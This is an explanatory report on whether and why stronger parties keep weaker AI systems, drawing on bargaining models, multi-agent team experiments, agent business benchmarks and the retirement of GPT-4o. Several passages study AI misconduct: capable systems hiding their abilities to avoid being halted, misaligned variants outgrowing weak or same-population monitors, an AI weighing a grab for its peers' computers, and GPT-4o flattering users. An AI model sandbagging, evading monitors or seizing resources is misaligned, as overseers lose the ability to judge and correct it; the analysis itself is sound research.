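People halt the AI's progress if they expect a later agreement to give them less than they have now. For example, people might get 60 today and the AI 20. A more capable AI could raise the total to 200, but it would be strong enough to leave people with only 40. People therefore halt its progress, and neither side gets any of the extra 120. If the AI could make a binding commitment today to leave them 70, people would let it continue and it would get 130.

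An AI that cares somewhat about human welfare can make this problem worse. In Mohseni's computed example, people halted progress that could have benefited both sides in 65 percent of possible later situations when the AI cared only about its own goal. The figure rose to 86 percent when human welfare made up 80 percent of what the AI cared about, because people already had such a good agreement that they had more to lose. It fell to zero only when human welfare made up about 99.5 percent of what the AI cared about.

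People also have to know how capable the AI is. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. This holds when the system loses little enough by hiding, the tests are unlikely to expose it, and highly capable systems are fairly rare. A coalition that stops AI systems for their capability alone may therefore keep the ones that hide it.

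A powerful AI with a weaker but improving partner could run a fixed copy of the partner's weights. It would then keep the partner's current services without the risk that the partner learns more.

### Which AI systems spread

Developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the kinds that survive may change over time. Mohseni models a population in which each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones leave nothing and so grow faster unless someone penalizes them. Developers can penalize a variant by retiring it, and customers can do so by no longer using it.

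Suppose aligned variants leave 10 percent of their resources to people. If monitors catch 30 percent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of those caught, misaligned variants lose an average of 15 percent and die out. If monitors catch only 15 percent, the average loss is 7.5 percent and misaligned variants take over. If a developer retires every misaligned variant it catches, those variants lose everything, so it has to catch only slightly more than 10 percent for misaligned variants to die out. The power to shut down an AI can therefore protect a weaker partner from stronger ones.

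Monitoring can fail if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer honest monitors remain as misaligned variants spread. In the example with a penalty of 15 percent, misaligned variants die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

The same reasoning applies to a weaker AI that stronger ones support out of goodwill. Stronger AIs that spent a tenth of their resources on it would grow more slowly than those that spent nothing, unless the support returned at least as much as it used. The model assumes that AIs grow faster when they keep more resources for themselves. That doesn't fit today's market well, because companies decide how many copies of an AI to run largely by what customers will pay for, and an AI that kept computing power for itself would leave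 its company less to sell.

### When a group of AI systems decides

The online essay *Defect or Cooperate* considers ten equally strong AIs that have to deal with one another directly, each controlling a tenth of the available computers. One could try to seize the rest, but it would lose everything if it failed. If the other nine have a 99 percent chance of stopping it, attacking brings an average of 1 percent of the computers and cooperating brings almost 10 percent. Attacking becomes better once that chance falls below about 91 percent. At 90 percent, attacking brings an average of 10 percent and cooperating brings 9 percent.

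The essay doesn't consider what happens if the nine turn on the tenth. If they succeeded, each would have about 11.1 percent of the computers. With a 99 percent chance of success, and nothing left if they failed, each could expect 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for leaving the tenth alone. The strength that protects the group from a rebel therefore also lets most members gain by expelling one. Fear of being next might stop them, but a member much weaker than the rest would be an obvious target.

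The essay also describes a compromise in which the group lets a member survive if it accepts a change to its goals. An AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as making paperclips, might agree to pursue it only in ways that don't harm people. The group would then keep a useful member, though it would no longer be quite the same system.

### Mitochondria, farm animals and horses

Some very unequal partners stay together in nature. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the cell control over the mitochondria. Mohseni argues that the weaker partner in such a pair lasts as long as the stronger one needs it. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

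The comparison with mitochondria may make a useful AI system look safer than it is. An engineer, or a stronger AI, can test a replacement alongside the old system and switch when it works, which evolution can't do with a mitochondrion. The cell's need for energy has kept the mitochondrion in place, but a coalition's need for a kind of work may only ensure that some system does it, not that the current one is kept.

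Domesticated animals have lasted because people control their breeding and find them useful. Mohseni points out that people who hope for a partnership with AI don't want to end up in that position. An AI model is already in that position, since its developer decides how many copies exist and how to change them. A farmer may keep a herd going for generations while sending each animal to slaughter. A company could likewise sell the same family of AI models for decades and retire every version in it.

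Horses are the closest parallel to an outdated AI model. They were property and expensive to keep, and machines took over their work. Mohseni reports that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), owners sold many draft horses for meat, and several breeds declined significantly.

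Unlike a horse, which had to eat every day whether or not there was work, an AI model can be stored on a disk for years. Some horses also survived because people liked them. One commenter under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that horses' past work shaped human values, so people now enjoy riding them. People who are fond of an old AI model could likewise keep it running, but it is harder to say why a stronger AI would be fond of it.

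### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with humanity sometimes point out that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) answers that weakness isn't the reason, since ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests from crops or carrying glue into small cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if the food were sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

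People can't trade with ants because they can't explain the job to them or promise to pay them. Even a very simple agreement would be worthwhile. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey for leaving a house, the owner wouldn't have to kill them. Grace thinks the comparison is misleading because people and AI systems can communicate.

Being able to communicate removes only one obstacle to keeping a weaker partner. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do things that people can't. Although a stronger AI could easily talk to an older AI model, the older model is usually in a worse position than the ants. People can't yet build a cheap artificial ant, but the stronger AI might already do everything the older model does, or could train a small model for the job.

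A stronger AI might offer a weaker one something in return for leaving a server peacefully, if the weaker one could otherwise cause trouble. If avoiding that trouble was worth $1,000 to the stronger AI, and storing the weaker AI's weights for a long time cost $100, both would benefit from an agreement to store them. The stronger AI would have to keep its promise after the weaker one had shut down.

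### A stronger party that wants little

Once an AI is fully independent, its partner adds nothing to its output, and only goodwill can give the AI a reason to keep it. Mohseni measures goodwill by the weight α that the AI gives to its partner's welfare, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. If keeping the partner means giving up 50 units of the AI's goal and benefits the partner by 10, the AI will do it only if α is above 50/60, or about 0.83. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, it gives up 500 units for the same benefit to the partner, so α has to be above about 0.98.

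This result depends on the AI having a goal it can never satisfy. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something might already have enough and lose very little by leaving its partner alone. Mohseni cites the argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and agrees in the case of people who want only goods to consume. Those people stay as well off as before if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have.

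In Mohseni's tests, the weight an AI had to give people's welfare depended heavily on the kind of goal it had. In the cases where the AI was very independent, had a strong bargaining position and could do people a lot of harm, the median weight required was 0.98 when the value of its goal grew with its capability and 0.51 when that value stayed fixed. The exact weights depend on how one measures each side's welfare, but the gap suggests that an AI whose goal has a fixed value would need much less goodwill to keep a weaker partner.

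An AI with a limited goal can still object to its partner's demands. People may want the power to correct it, and correction could interfere with that goal. Mohseni finds that the AI then needs some goodwill, and more if people are likely to use that power. Likewise, a stronger AI could more easily tolerate a weaker AI that wanted only its upkeep than one that wanted a say in the stronger AI's decisions.

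It is uncertain whether powerful AI systems will have modest goals. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* from If Anyone Builds It points out that a person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their wish to improve the world is not, so they always want more. An AI with many goals would likewise be insatiable if even one of them had no limit.

Even an AI that always wanted more resources would leave a weaker partner alone if it would lose more than it gained by removing it. It might lose a lot by removing people who could resist, hide or cause damage. But it could remove a weaker AI on a server it controlled with almost no effort or loss, so the weaker AI would depend much more on the stronger one having modest goals or some goodwill.

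Some stronger parties might also benefit from being generous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes this argument about today's developers, who are stronger than their AI systems. If an AI develops an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, refusing it can needlessly turn a cooperative system into an adversary. The essay recommends considering such requests as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously and granting them would not make it less useful or risk making it more ambitiously misaligned. A request to preserve the AI's weights could easily qualify, but a request for a thousand servers would not, because the developer could no longer use those servers for other work.

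## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Game-theoretic models start from known values for what a coalition produces with and without a system, but anyone running a real team has to measure them. Researchers have started measuring them in small teams of language models, and have used the results to decide which agent gets a job, how much it earns and which agent needs improvement.

### Auctions for work

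In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four agents compete for each task. They run on Qwen3 models, which anyone can download and which range from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Suppliers bill by the token, a small piece of text, and the largest model costs about seven times as much per token as the smallest.

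The 753 tasks were research questions and programming problems that took human experts from a few seconds to an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest agent working alone reached 87 percent of the largest agent's accuracy in research and 92 percent in programming. On the hardest, it reached 25 percent in research and 17 percent in programming.

To bid for a task, an agent writes a short plan. The system estimates the cost from the plan's length and the agent's price. It estimates the value from a statistical property of the text and from scores that all four agents give the plan. The system provisionally picks the agent with the best balance of value and cost. Any cheaper agent can then look at winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and submit a better bid before the work starts.

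The team answered 67.3 percent of the research questions correctly, compared with 63.8 percent for the largest agent alone. In programming, the team scored 61.1 percent and the largest agent alone scored 58.4 percent. The team cost 35 percent less and gave the largest agent 52 percent less work.

Alazraki and colleagues then calculated each agent's Shapley value by running the auction with every possible subset of the agents. An absent agent could not bid, score plans or add to the shared memory. On the hardest programming tasks, the agents' percentage shares of the total were:

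| Agent's size (parameters) | Price per million tokens | Share without memory | Share with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $0.05 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| 8 billion | $0.09 | 9.6 | 26.5 |
| 14 billion | $0.16 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion | $0.36 | 65.8 | 30.4 |

Memory lowered the largest agent's share at every level of difficulty, in both research and programming, and generally raised the shares of the two smallest. If the shares divide up the team's accuracy, the largest agent's part fell from about 16 percentage points to 8 on these tasks while the team's accuracy rose slightly, so its share didn't fall just because the others had added something on top. The memory included the largest agent's plans, so it was helping cheaper agents take over its work. A company that supplied the largest model to such a team might prefer to keep that model's plans private.

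Without memory, the largest agent had the highest share everywhere, even where another agent completed more tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its scoring of the other agents' plans. Counting only completed tasks would have undervalued this agent.

The team had no reason to drop the largest agent, even if it rarely won. The experiment priced agents by the token, and the whole auction used less than 1 percent of the computing, so keeping an extra bidder cost almost nothing. Whoever hosts the model would bear the cost of its idle time. A host that had reserved machines for the largest model would lose about half its work from this team and still have to pay for the machines.

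In Eslami's simulation, which subtracts each agent's price before giving credit, using all eight agents did much worse than using the best two or so, and worse than even a team picked at random. Eslami's formulas imply that the six extra agents improved the work by about 0.04, on a scale where perfect work is worth 1, but their prices subtracted 0.30 and duplicated effort another 0.15.

Choosing the right members is harder when the estimates of their value are poor. In a separate set of runs, Eslami added errors to these estimates that were about as large as the contributions. The share of tasks on which the procedure found the best team fell from 87.5 percent to 3.5 percent, but it still achieved 79 percent of the best possible result. So a team chosen this way can work fairly well while leaving out agents that belong on the best team. The simulation used no language models, and real ones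 may combine in less orderly ways.

### Rewriting, paying and training

In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to find and improve the weakest member of a team. Their team of seven agents trades shares. Three agents analyze news, prices and company accounts, three turn the analyses into an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook, and a trader makes the decision. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by how much returns vary.

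Seven agents can form 128 groups, counting the empty one, and testing them all would take 448 calls to the model. But a group can trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one agent that writes an outlook. Xia and colleagues give every other group a value of zero, which leaves 49 to test. Many of these groups share agents that would write the same report from the same information in each, so the system reuses the reports and needs only 73 calls.

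Every five trading days, the system finds the agent with the lowest Shapley value. If that value is below a threshold, a language model reviews the agent's good and bad decisions and adds the lessons to its instructions. Xia and colleagues tested this on four technology stocks over two three-month periods, and returns were higher than without the rewriting in all eight cases. On Meta's shares in late 2024, the return rose from 4.4 percent to 13.7 percent. On Nvidia's in early 2025, the team still lost 21.8 percent, compared with 41.7 percent without the rewriting.

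The experiment's baseline was a team whose instructions nobody revised. Revising a randomly chosen agent's instructions might have helped as much, so the experiment doesn't show that the Shapley values identified the right agent to revise. The trader gets a large part of the credit when the team does well, because no group can earn anything without one. But all seven agents run on the same model, GLM-4-Flash, so another copy with the same instructions could take over the trader's job at once. Deleting the weakest agent would still leave the model running in the other six.

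Agents can also use their contributions to decide how to divide a shared gain. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Escape Room, in which one agent can pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Neither wants to pull the lever without compensation. Agents that could not negotiate always failed, and ordinary negotiation worked only sometimes. Agents instructed to reason about what each contributed cooperated and split the net gain of 9 almost equally.

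The formula that Hua and colleagues give for this final settlement doesn't quite produce a Shapley value. Every term in it contains the same number, which is what the full team would lose without the agent, so the average is also that number. In Escape Room, each of the two agents could claim the whole 9, and they would have to bargain down from a combined claim of 18.

In a more realistic test, six agents played the staff of a software company. Hua and colleagues compared each agent's share of the reward with a range based on the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes it had produced. For a body mass index calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half the bug fixes, but received 25 percent of the reward, below its range of 31 to 47 percent. The chief technology officer made two decisions and also received 25 percent, above its range of 5 to 12 percent. The rewards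 matched the ranges better for a painting app, where the programmer's 35 percent was within its range. A company that used the calculator rewards to decide which agents to keep would have valued the technology officer as highly as the programmer.

Ben-Gal and Tong used agents' contributions to train them. Their main test had 21 teams of nine agents solving school mathematics problems, all running on the same small model. Some agents learned from the team's result, so chance variation in the other eight agents' work also affected what each one learned. Others learned from an estimate of their own contribution. At the three learning rates chosen for the test, the agents that learned from their own contribution were more accurate after training in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the fastest of these rates, four of the ten agents that learned from the team's result became much worse than before training,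 while none of those that learned from their own contribution did. An earlier test with teams of three, which used a different estimate of contribution, showed no benefit.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when a team rewards only the agent whose answer it uses, and that choice depends on the answers, an agent learns to get its answer picked, even at the expense of a better agent. In eight small simulated systems, this rule always produced a worse team than rewarding every agent for the shared result. An agent would face the same pressure if being picked were what kept it running.

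### When a team is better off without an agent

An agent's contribution to a team can be negative. The router in Ben-Gal and Tong's example picks the first agent's answer 80 percent of the time. If that answer is wrong and the second agent's is right, the team succeeds only 20 percent of the time. Without the first agent it would always succeed, so that agent's contribution is −0.8.

The same thing can happen on average. Suppose the first agent supplies four-fifths of the team's answers and is right 60 percent of the time, while the second supplies the rest and is right 70 percent of the time. The team is then right 62 percent of the time, so it would gain 8 percentage points by using only the second agent, even if the first cost nothing to run.

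This calculation removes an agent and leaves the other's answers unchanged. Ben-Gal and Tong also describe a test called retention, which compares an agent's answer with the average of what it usually produces. In the example, a right answer from the first agent scores 0.32 and a wrong one −0.48. Since the agent is right 60 percent of the time, its average score is zero. An excellent agent and a useless one would also average zero, because the test compares each agent with itself. Retention helps in training, where the aim is to reinforce an agent's better answers, but an owner can't use it to decide whether to keep the agent.

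The effect of deleting an agent is harder to interpret when agents work in sequence, because later agents respond to earlier ones. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying the record of a job up to the missing agent's first turn and having the other agents redo everything after that. A stand-in, which either does nothing or is a fixed reference model, takes the missing agent's turns. They would use the resulting Shapley values, including negative ones, to train the agents, but have not yet tested the method.

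An agent's measured contribution can depend heavily on what replaces it in the test. Suppose a team scores 0.90 with its analyst, 0.30 with nobody in that role and 0.88 with an older model in it. The analyst contributes 0.60 compared with an empty role, but only 0.02 compared with the older model. An owner who has the older model available should use the second figure, for the same reason that the institution in the earlier example compared system A with B. Using only the first figure would lead the owner to overpay for the analyst.

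Rerunning a team also adds randomness, since a language model may respond differently the second time. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by having a language model trace which agents' statements the final answer relies on. They tested this on 50 medical questions with three agents that worked separately on different parts of each answer. The method took about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the full Shapley calculation, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the full calculation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Deleting each agent in turn took about 55 calls and reached only 0.58. However, agents that never interact are an easy case, and the method relies on a model to judge which statements support which.

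Jiang and colleagues also point out a problem with judging agents' value by deleting them one at a time. If two agents supply the same essential fact, the team can lose either one without harm, so both look worthless. An owner who dropped both would lose the fact, so after dropping one, the owner has to test the other again.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in the work of individual agents in four larger teams, whose jobs included summarizing meetings and answering medical safety questions. Moderate or severe errors usually did more damage when the agent contributed more. But some agents that added little could ruin the result because of their position in the workflow. An owner deciding whether to keep such an agent therefore has to estimate its contribution and its risk separately.

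### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In these teams, someone outside the team sets the rules and divides the credit. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do better by making binding agreements with each other.

The game has two players on a board of sixteen squares. To enter a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that color. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red or all blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The players can promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves, but they can later break those promises. Six models played on 80 boards, each model against a copy of itself.

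Without contracts, players failed to keep 32 percent of such promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Together, the players earned 77 percent of the maximum possible.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the most successful version, a separate model turned the agreement into code, both players approved it, and the program transferred the chips automatically. A player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. Joint earnings rose to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, up from 61 percent.

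Enforcement alone wasn't enough to help both players finish. In another version, the contract was the negotiation itself, in ordinary language, and a model reread it every turn to decide which payments it covered. On boards where the players needed each other, both finished in 46 percent of games, fewer than with no contract. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but both kinds usually covered fewer than needed, so the players had to make further deals. Players with an ordinary-language contract made half as many of these deals, often refusing on the grounds that they already had an agreement.

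On half of the boards, only one player could finish alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A stronger player that gains nothing from a contract has no reason to sign it, so the models may have agreed because they negotiated poorly. When they could bargain over points instead of squares, the terms on these boards were often very unequal, and in 39 percent of cases only one player was to receive anything. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

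Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, that are well behind the best systems of late 2026. More capable models might drive harder bargains, or find deals that benefit both sides. Each game was a single encounter, so a player could not lose future business by breaking its word. The contracts worked because a program outside the game enforced them, and neither player could switch off the program or the other player. Humans and a powerful AI might have no such enforcer.

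### Agents that have to cover their costs

An agent that paid its own bills would need to keep earning more than it spent. Several simulated businesses test part of this ability. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run fails if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row.

The $2 fee is small, but early agents could fail for reasons that had little to do with money. In one run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived. It then mistook the lack of sales for a business failure and announced after about 18 simulated days that it was closing. When the charges continued, it emailed a complaint about unauthorized fees.

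Newer agents do much better. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that in a later version, Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over a simulated year. That is a gain of roughly $14 a day, so the agent would lose money if it also had to pay more than $14 a day for computing that the simulation left out.

In *AutoVend* (October 2026), an AI agent manages vending machines for 180 days, starting with $39,920. The accounts it receives each day include rent, labor, a daily fee and fines for expired stock, but not the cost of computing. An agent could therefore make a profit in AutoVend and still cost its owner more than it earned.

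A rule that shuts down any agent that is losing money could also end good businesses early. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a larger company and has to invest in growth. Claude Fable 5's best run started with $1 million and finished with $12.6 million, but its cash first fell as it spent on new customers and product development. An owner who looked only at the bank balance might have stopped it then. To get through such a period, an independent AI agent would need someone willing to lend to it, much as a human founder would ask investors for patience.

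*AhaBench* (2026) has stricter rules. It ends a run when the business has lost $500 or has gone 20 days without a successful order, and it adds phishing emails, refunds and broken machines. Bankruptcy ends one agent's business but doesn't affect the model, which AhaBench tests in five separate runs.

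## What happened when widely used models were retired

A model whose simulated business goes bankrupt stays available for the next run, but companies do retire models that people use every day, and some users fight to keep them. The longest fight has been over GPT-4o, a model for text, images and sound that OpenAI released in May 2024.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people posted protests and petitions within hours, as Huiqian Lai recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. Free users never got it back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

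This was the campaign's only victory, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the movement by a Chinese technology outlet. Even then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the company would watch how much people used the older models before deciding how long to keep them.

In September 2025, users who had selected the restored GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the company was sending such conversations to newer models that it considered better at handling distress. OpenAI had in effect already withdrawn GPT-4o from the conversations that mattered most to people who used it mainly for comfort.

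On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

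Supporters disputed that figure in a petition of February 2. They pointed out that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. The objection has some merit. If one daily user in twenty was a paying subscriber, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, though more might have stayed with GPT-4o if it had remained the default.

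Another petition, asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, had more than 21,000 signatures by mid-February, as Small reported in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (2026). Fans in China, where people need special software to reach ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice" by giving users two weeks.

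OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the date it had announced. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use the model inside their own custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's help pages. The company planned to end developers' access to fans' favorite version, the conversational one, three days after the ChatGPT retirement. Developers could still use other versions, but many fans thought these were much worse.

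### Lawsuits over the same qualities

GPT-4o's warmth also had risks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost anything users said, including plainly dangerous decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. Families began suing OpenAI that August. In November, seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Small reported that several wrongful-death suits name the model.

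OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. They would have given any owner a reason to retire the model, since doing so could prevent claims about future conversations, though it could not undo claims about past ones.

VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is hard to test, since people also campaign for harmless products. But if the critic is even partly right, strong demand for a system can be a sign of the risk in keeping it, so an owner can't simply count that demand as a benefit.

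### From "bring it back" to "don't delete it"

After February the campaigners gradually asked for less. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on February 28, bringing several hundred paper cranes. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI itself had assessed GPT-4o as a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. If OpenAI would not publish the weights yet, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete them.

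On October 7, a long-time supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a policy of publishing the weights of retired models as an archive. Under this policy, OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret and would not have to pay to run the models. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but too valuable to ever release.

Those two positions are compatible, because a model can earn too little to justify the machines it runs on while its weights still contain trade secrets. OpenAI also could not take the weights back once they were published, or stop anyone from running the version that the lawsuits are about. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded by October 11.

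By then 23,930 people had signed the petition to keep GPT-4o available, but only 472 had signed the February petition to release its weights for research. The numbers suggest that most supporters wanted to talk to the model and had little interest in weights they would need expensive hardware to run. But the comparison isn't a fair measure of what people wanted, because the second petition was newer and more technical.

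OpenAI shut down the earliest developer version of GPT-4o, from May 13, 2024, on October 23, 2026, as scheduled. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had turned off a group of old models on October 23, including some dated versions of GPT-4o. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns for developers no longer included the May 2024 version. The August and November 2024 versions were still on the list and will end on January 14, 2027.

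### What the protesters valued

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two people read all 1,482 posts and labeled what each one expressed about GPT-4o. In a third of the posts, users treated the model as more than a tool, and in 22.5 percent they treated it as a companion. One user had named their companion Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model.

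Practical reasons were less common. About 13 percent of posts showed some practical dependence on GPT-4o, and only 55 posts, fewer than 4 percent, were about productivity or automating tasks. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Lai also reports that 27 percent of posts expressed emotional attachment. That figure is consistent with the others only if it excludes posts that merely called the model more than a tool.

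All these percentages describe posts by people who had joined a campaign. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 416 of them, or 28 percent. About a third of the posts, 489 in total, treated the model as more than a tool, and a few devoted people could have written much of that third. More than half of all the posts received none of the ten labels.

The sample is good evidence of why people protested, and it suggests that attachment was a more common reason than work. It can't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way or how many would have cancelled their subscriptions, which are the important numbers for an owner deciding whether to keep a model.

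Lai also found that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model. About half of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights, choice or consent, compared with 15 percent of the 1,410 posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group is tiny, and the word search used to find it missed most of the posts that human readers thought were complaining about lost choice. Still, the pattern is plausible, and a company might calm part of a protest by giving more notice, without keeping the model permanently.

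### What OpenAI stood to lose

Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's daily users came to about 100,000 people. If each paid $20 a month and one in five had cancelled over the retirement, OpenAI would have lost $400,000 a month, less whatever it saved by not running the model. The other 80,000 would have complained but kept paying to use GPT-5.2. As in the example of institution H and its two suppliers, the owner's loss depends on what happens once the replacement is in place.

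The users' loss could be far larger than the company's. Someone willing to pay $200 a month for GPT-4o still paid $20, because the subscription cost everyone the same. Intense attachment therefore had little effect on OpenAI's income, except by making users more likely to cancel. It also left users with little bargaining power. Lai found few posts about moving to another company's model, probably because people who thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o couldn't move it elsewhere.

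Legal risk could easily outweigh the income. With the invented figures above, one $10 million judgment over a new death would cost as much as the lost subscriptions would bring in over 25 months.

In August 2025, the protest did lead OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months. The demand also showed the company what a replacement had to do. It used the six months to make its newer models more like GPT-4o, and gave those improvements as a reason for retiring it.

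In other cases, users' wishes hardly count. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities cut off millions of people's AI companions overnight that year. One 24-year-old, Li Linlin, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. A company might reconsider because of protests or lost subscriptions, but a government that objects to the attachment itself has no such reason to.

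### Why a little-used model is expensive

Anthropic gives cost as the reason it can't keep every old model in service. Even a model with few users can be expensive to keep running, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a group of machines costs $30,000 a month, holds one large model and can handle 20 conversations at once. In a 30-day month it can provide 14,400 hours of conversation. A popular new model that keeps the machines 70 percent busy costs about $3 for each hour of conversation. An old model needs its own group of the same size to hold its weights, so if it keeps those machines 5 percent busy, each hour costs about $42.

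That 5 percent is an average of one conversation at a time, but users don't arrive evenly. If a news story about the old model brings 30 people at once, ten of them have to wait. The company could avoid this by reserving a second group of machines, which would raise the cost to about $83 an hour. It could instead borrow machines from the new model when needed, but loading a very large set of weights takes time, and the machines can't serve anyone while they load it. Researchers can cause even sharper peaks by sending thousands of questions in one afternoon.

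Maintenance adds to the cost of keeping an old model available. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz separates the cost of having machines ready from the cost of keeping the model compatible with a company's changing software. He doesn't know even roughly how large these costs are, and the companies don't publish them. He still thinks continued access to major models would be worth paying for, as an act of goodwill and for research.

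Users can lower the cost by accepting worse service. If they waited their turn, one group of machines could handle the 30 people in the example. A company could also run the model only on certain days, or limit how many questions each person may ask. These arrangements suit a researcher better than someone who wants comfort late at night.

Some customers may be able to pay for the idle machines themselves. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they can arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This solves the problem of the single subscription price, because a customer who values an old model highly can pay what it costs to run. A firm with a large product built on the model might pay that much, but few individuals could.

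### Competing with much cheaper successors

An old model also has to compete with replacements whose prices keep falling, at a pace that varies widely by type of task. If the cost of reaching a given test score fell tenfold a year, for example, reaching the same score would cost a tenth as much a year later.

At that rate, work that costs $100 on a new model would cost $10 a year later on the cheapest equally capable model. After 21 months, the time between GPT-4o's release and its removal from ChatGPT, it would cost a little under $2. Better chips and software also make the old model cheaper to run, so the real gap is smaller. But much of the saving comes from new models that do the same work with less computing, which doesn't reduce the cost of running the old one.

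In its list for developers, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, which was once the company's leading model. It recommends the same replacement for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which it sold as small, cheap models.

GPT-4o's admirers, however, were rarely asking for test scores. A replacement can match an old model on every test and still sound unfamiliar. Batista also warns developers that a recommended replacement may answer differently and have different limits, so software that worked with the old model may need changes. On OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, people asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it had a replacement that behaved the same way, and to keep two old speech models because listeners knew their voices. One developer feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game.

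### Why Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3

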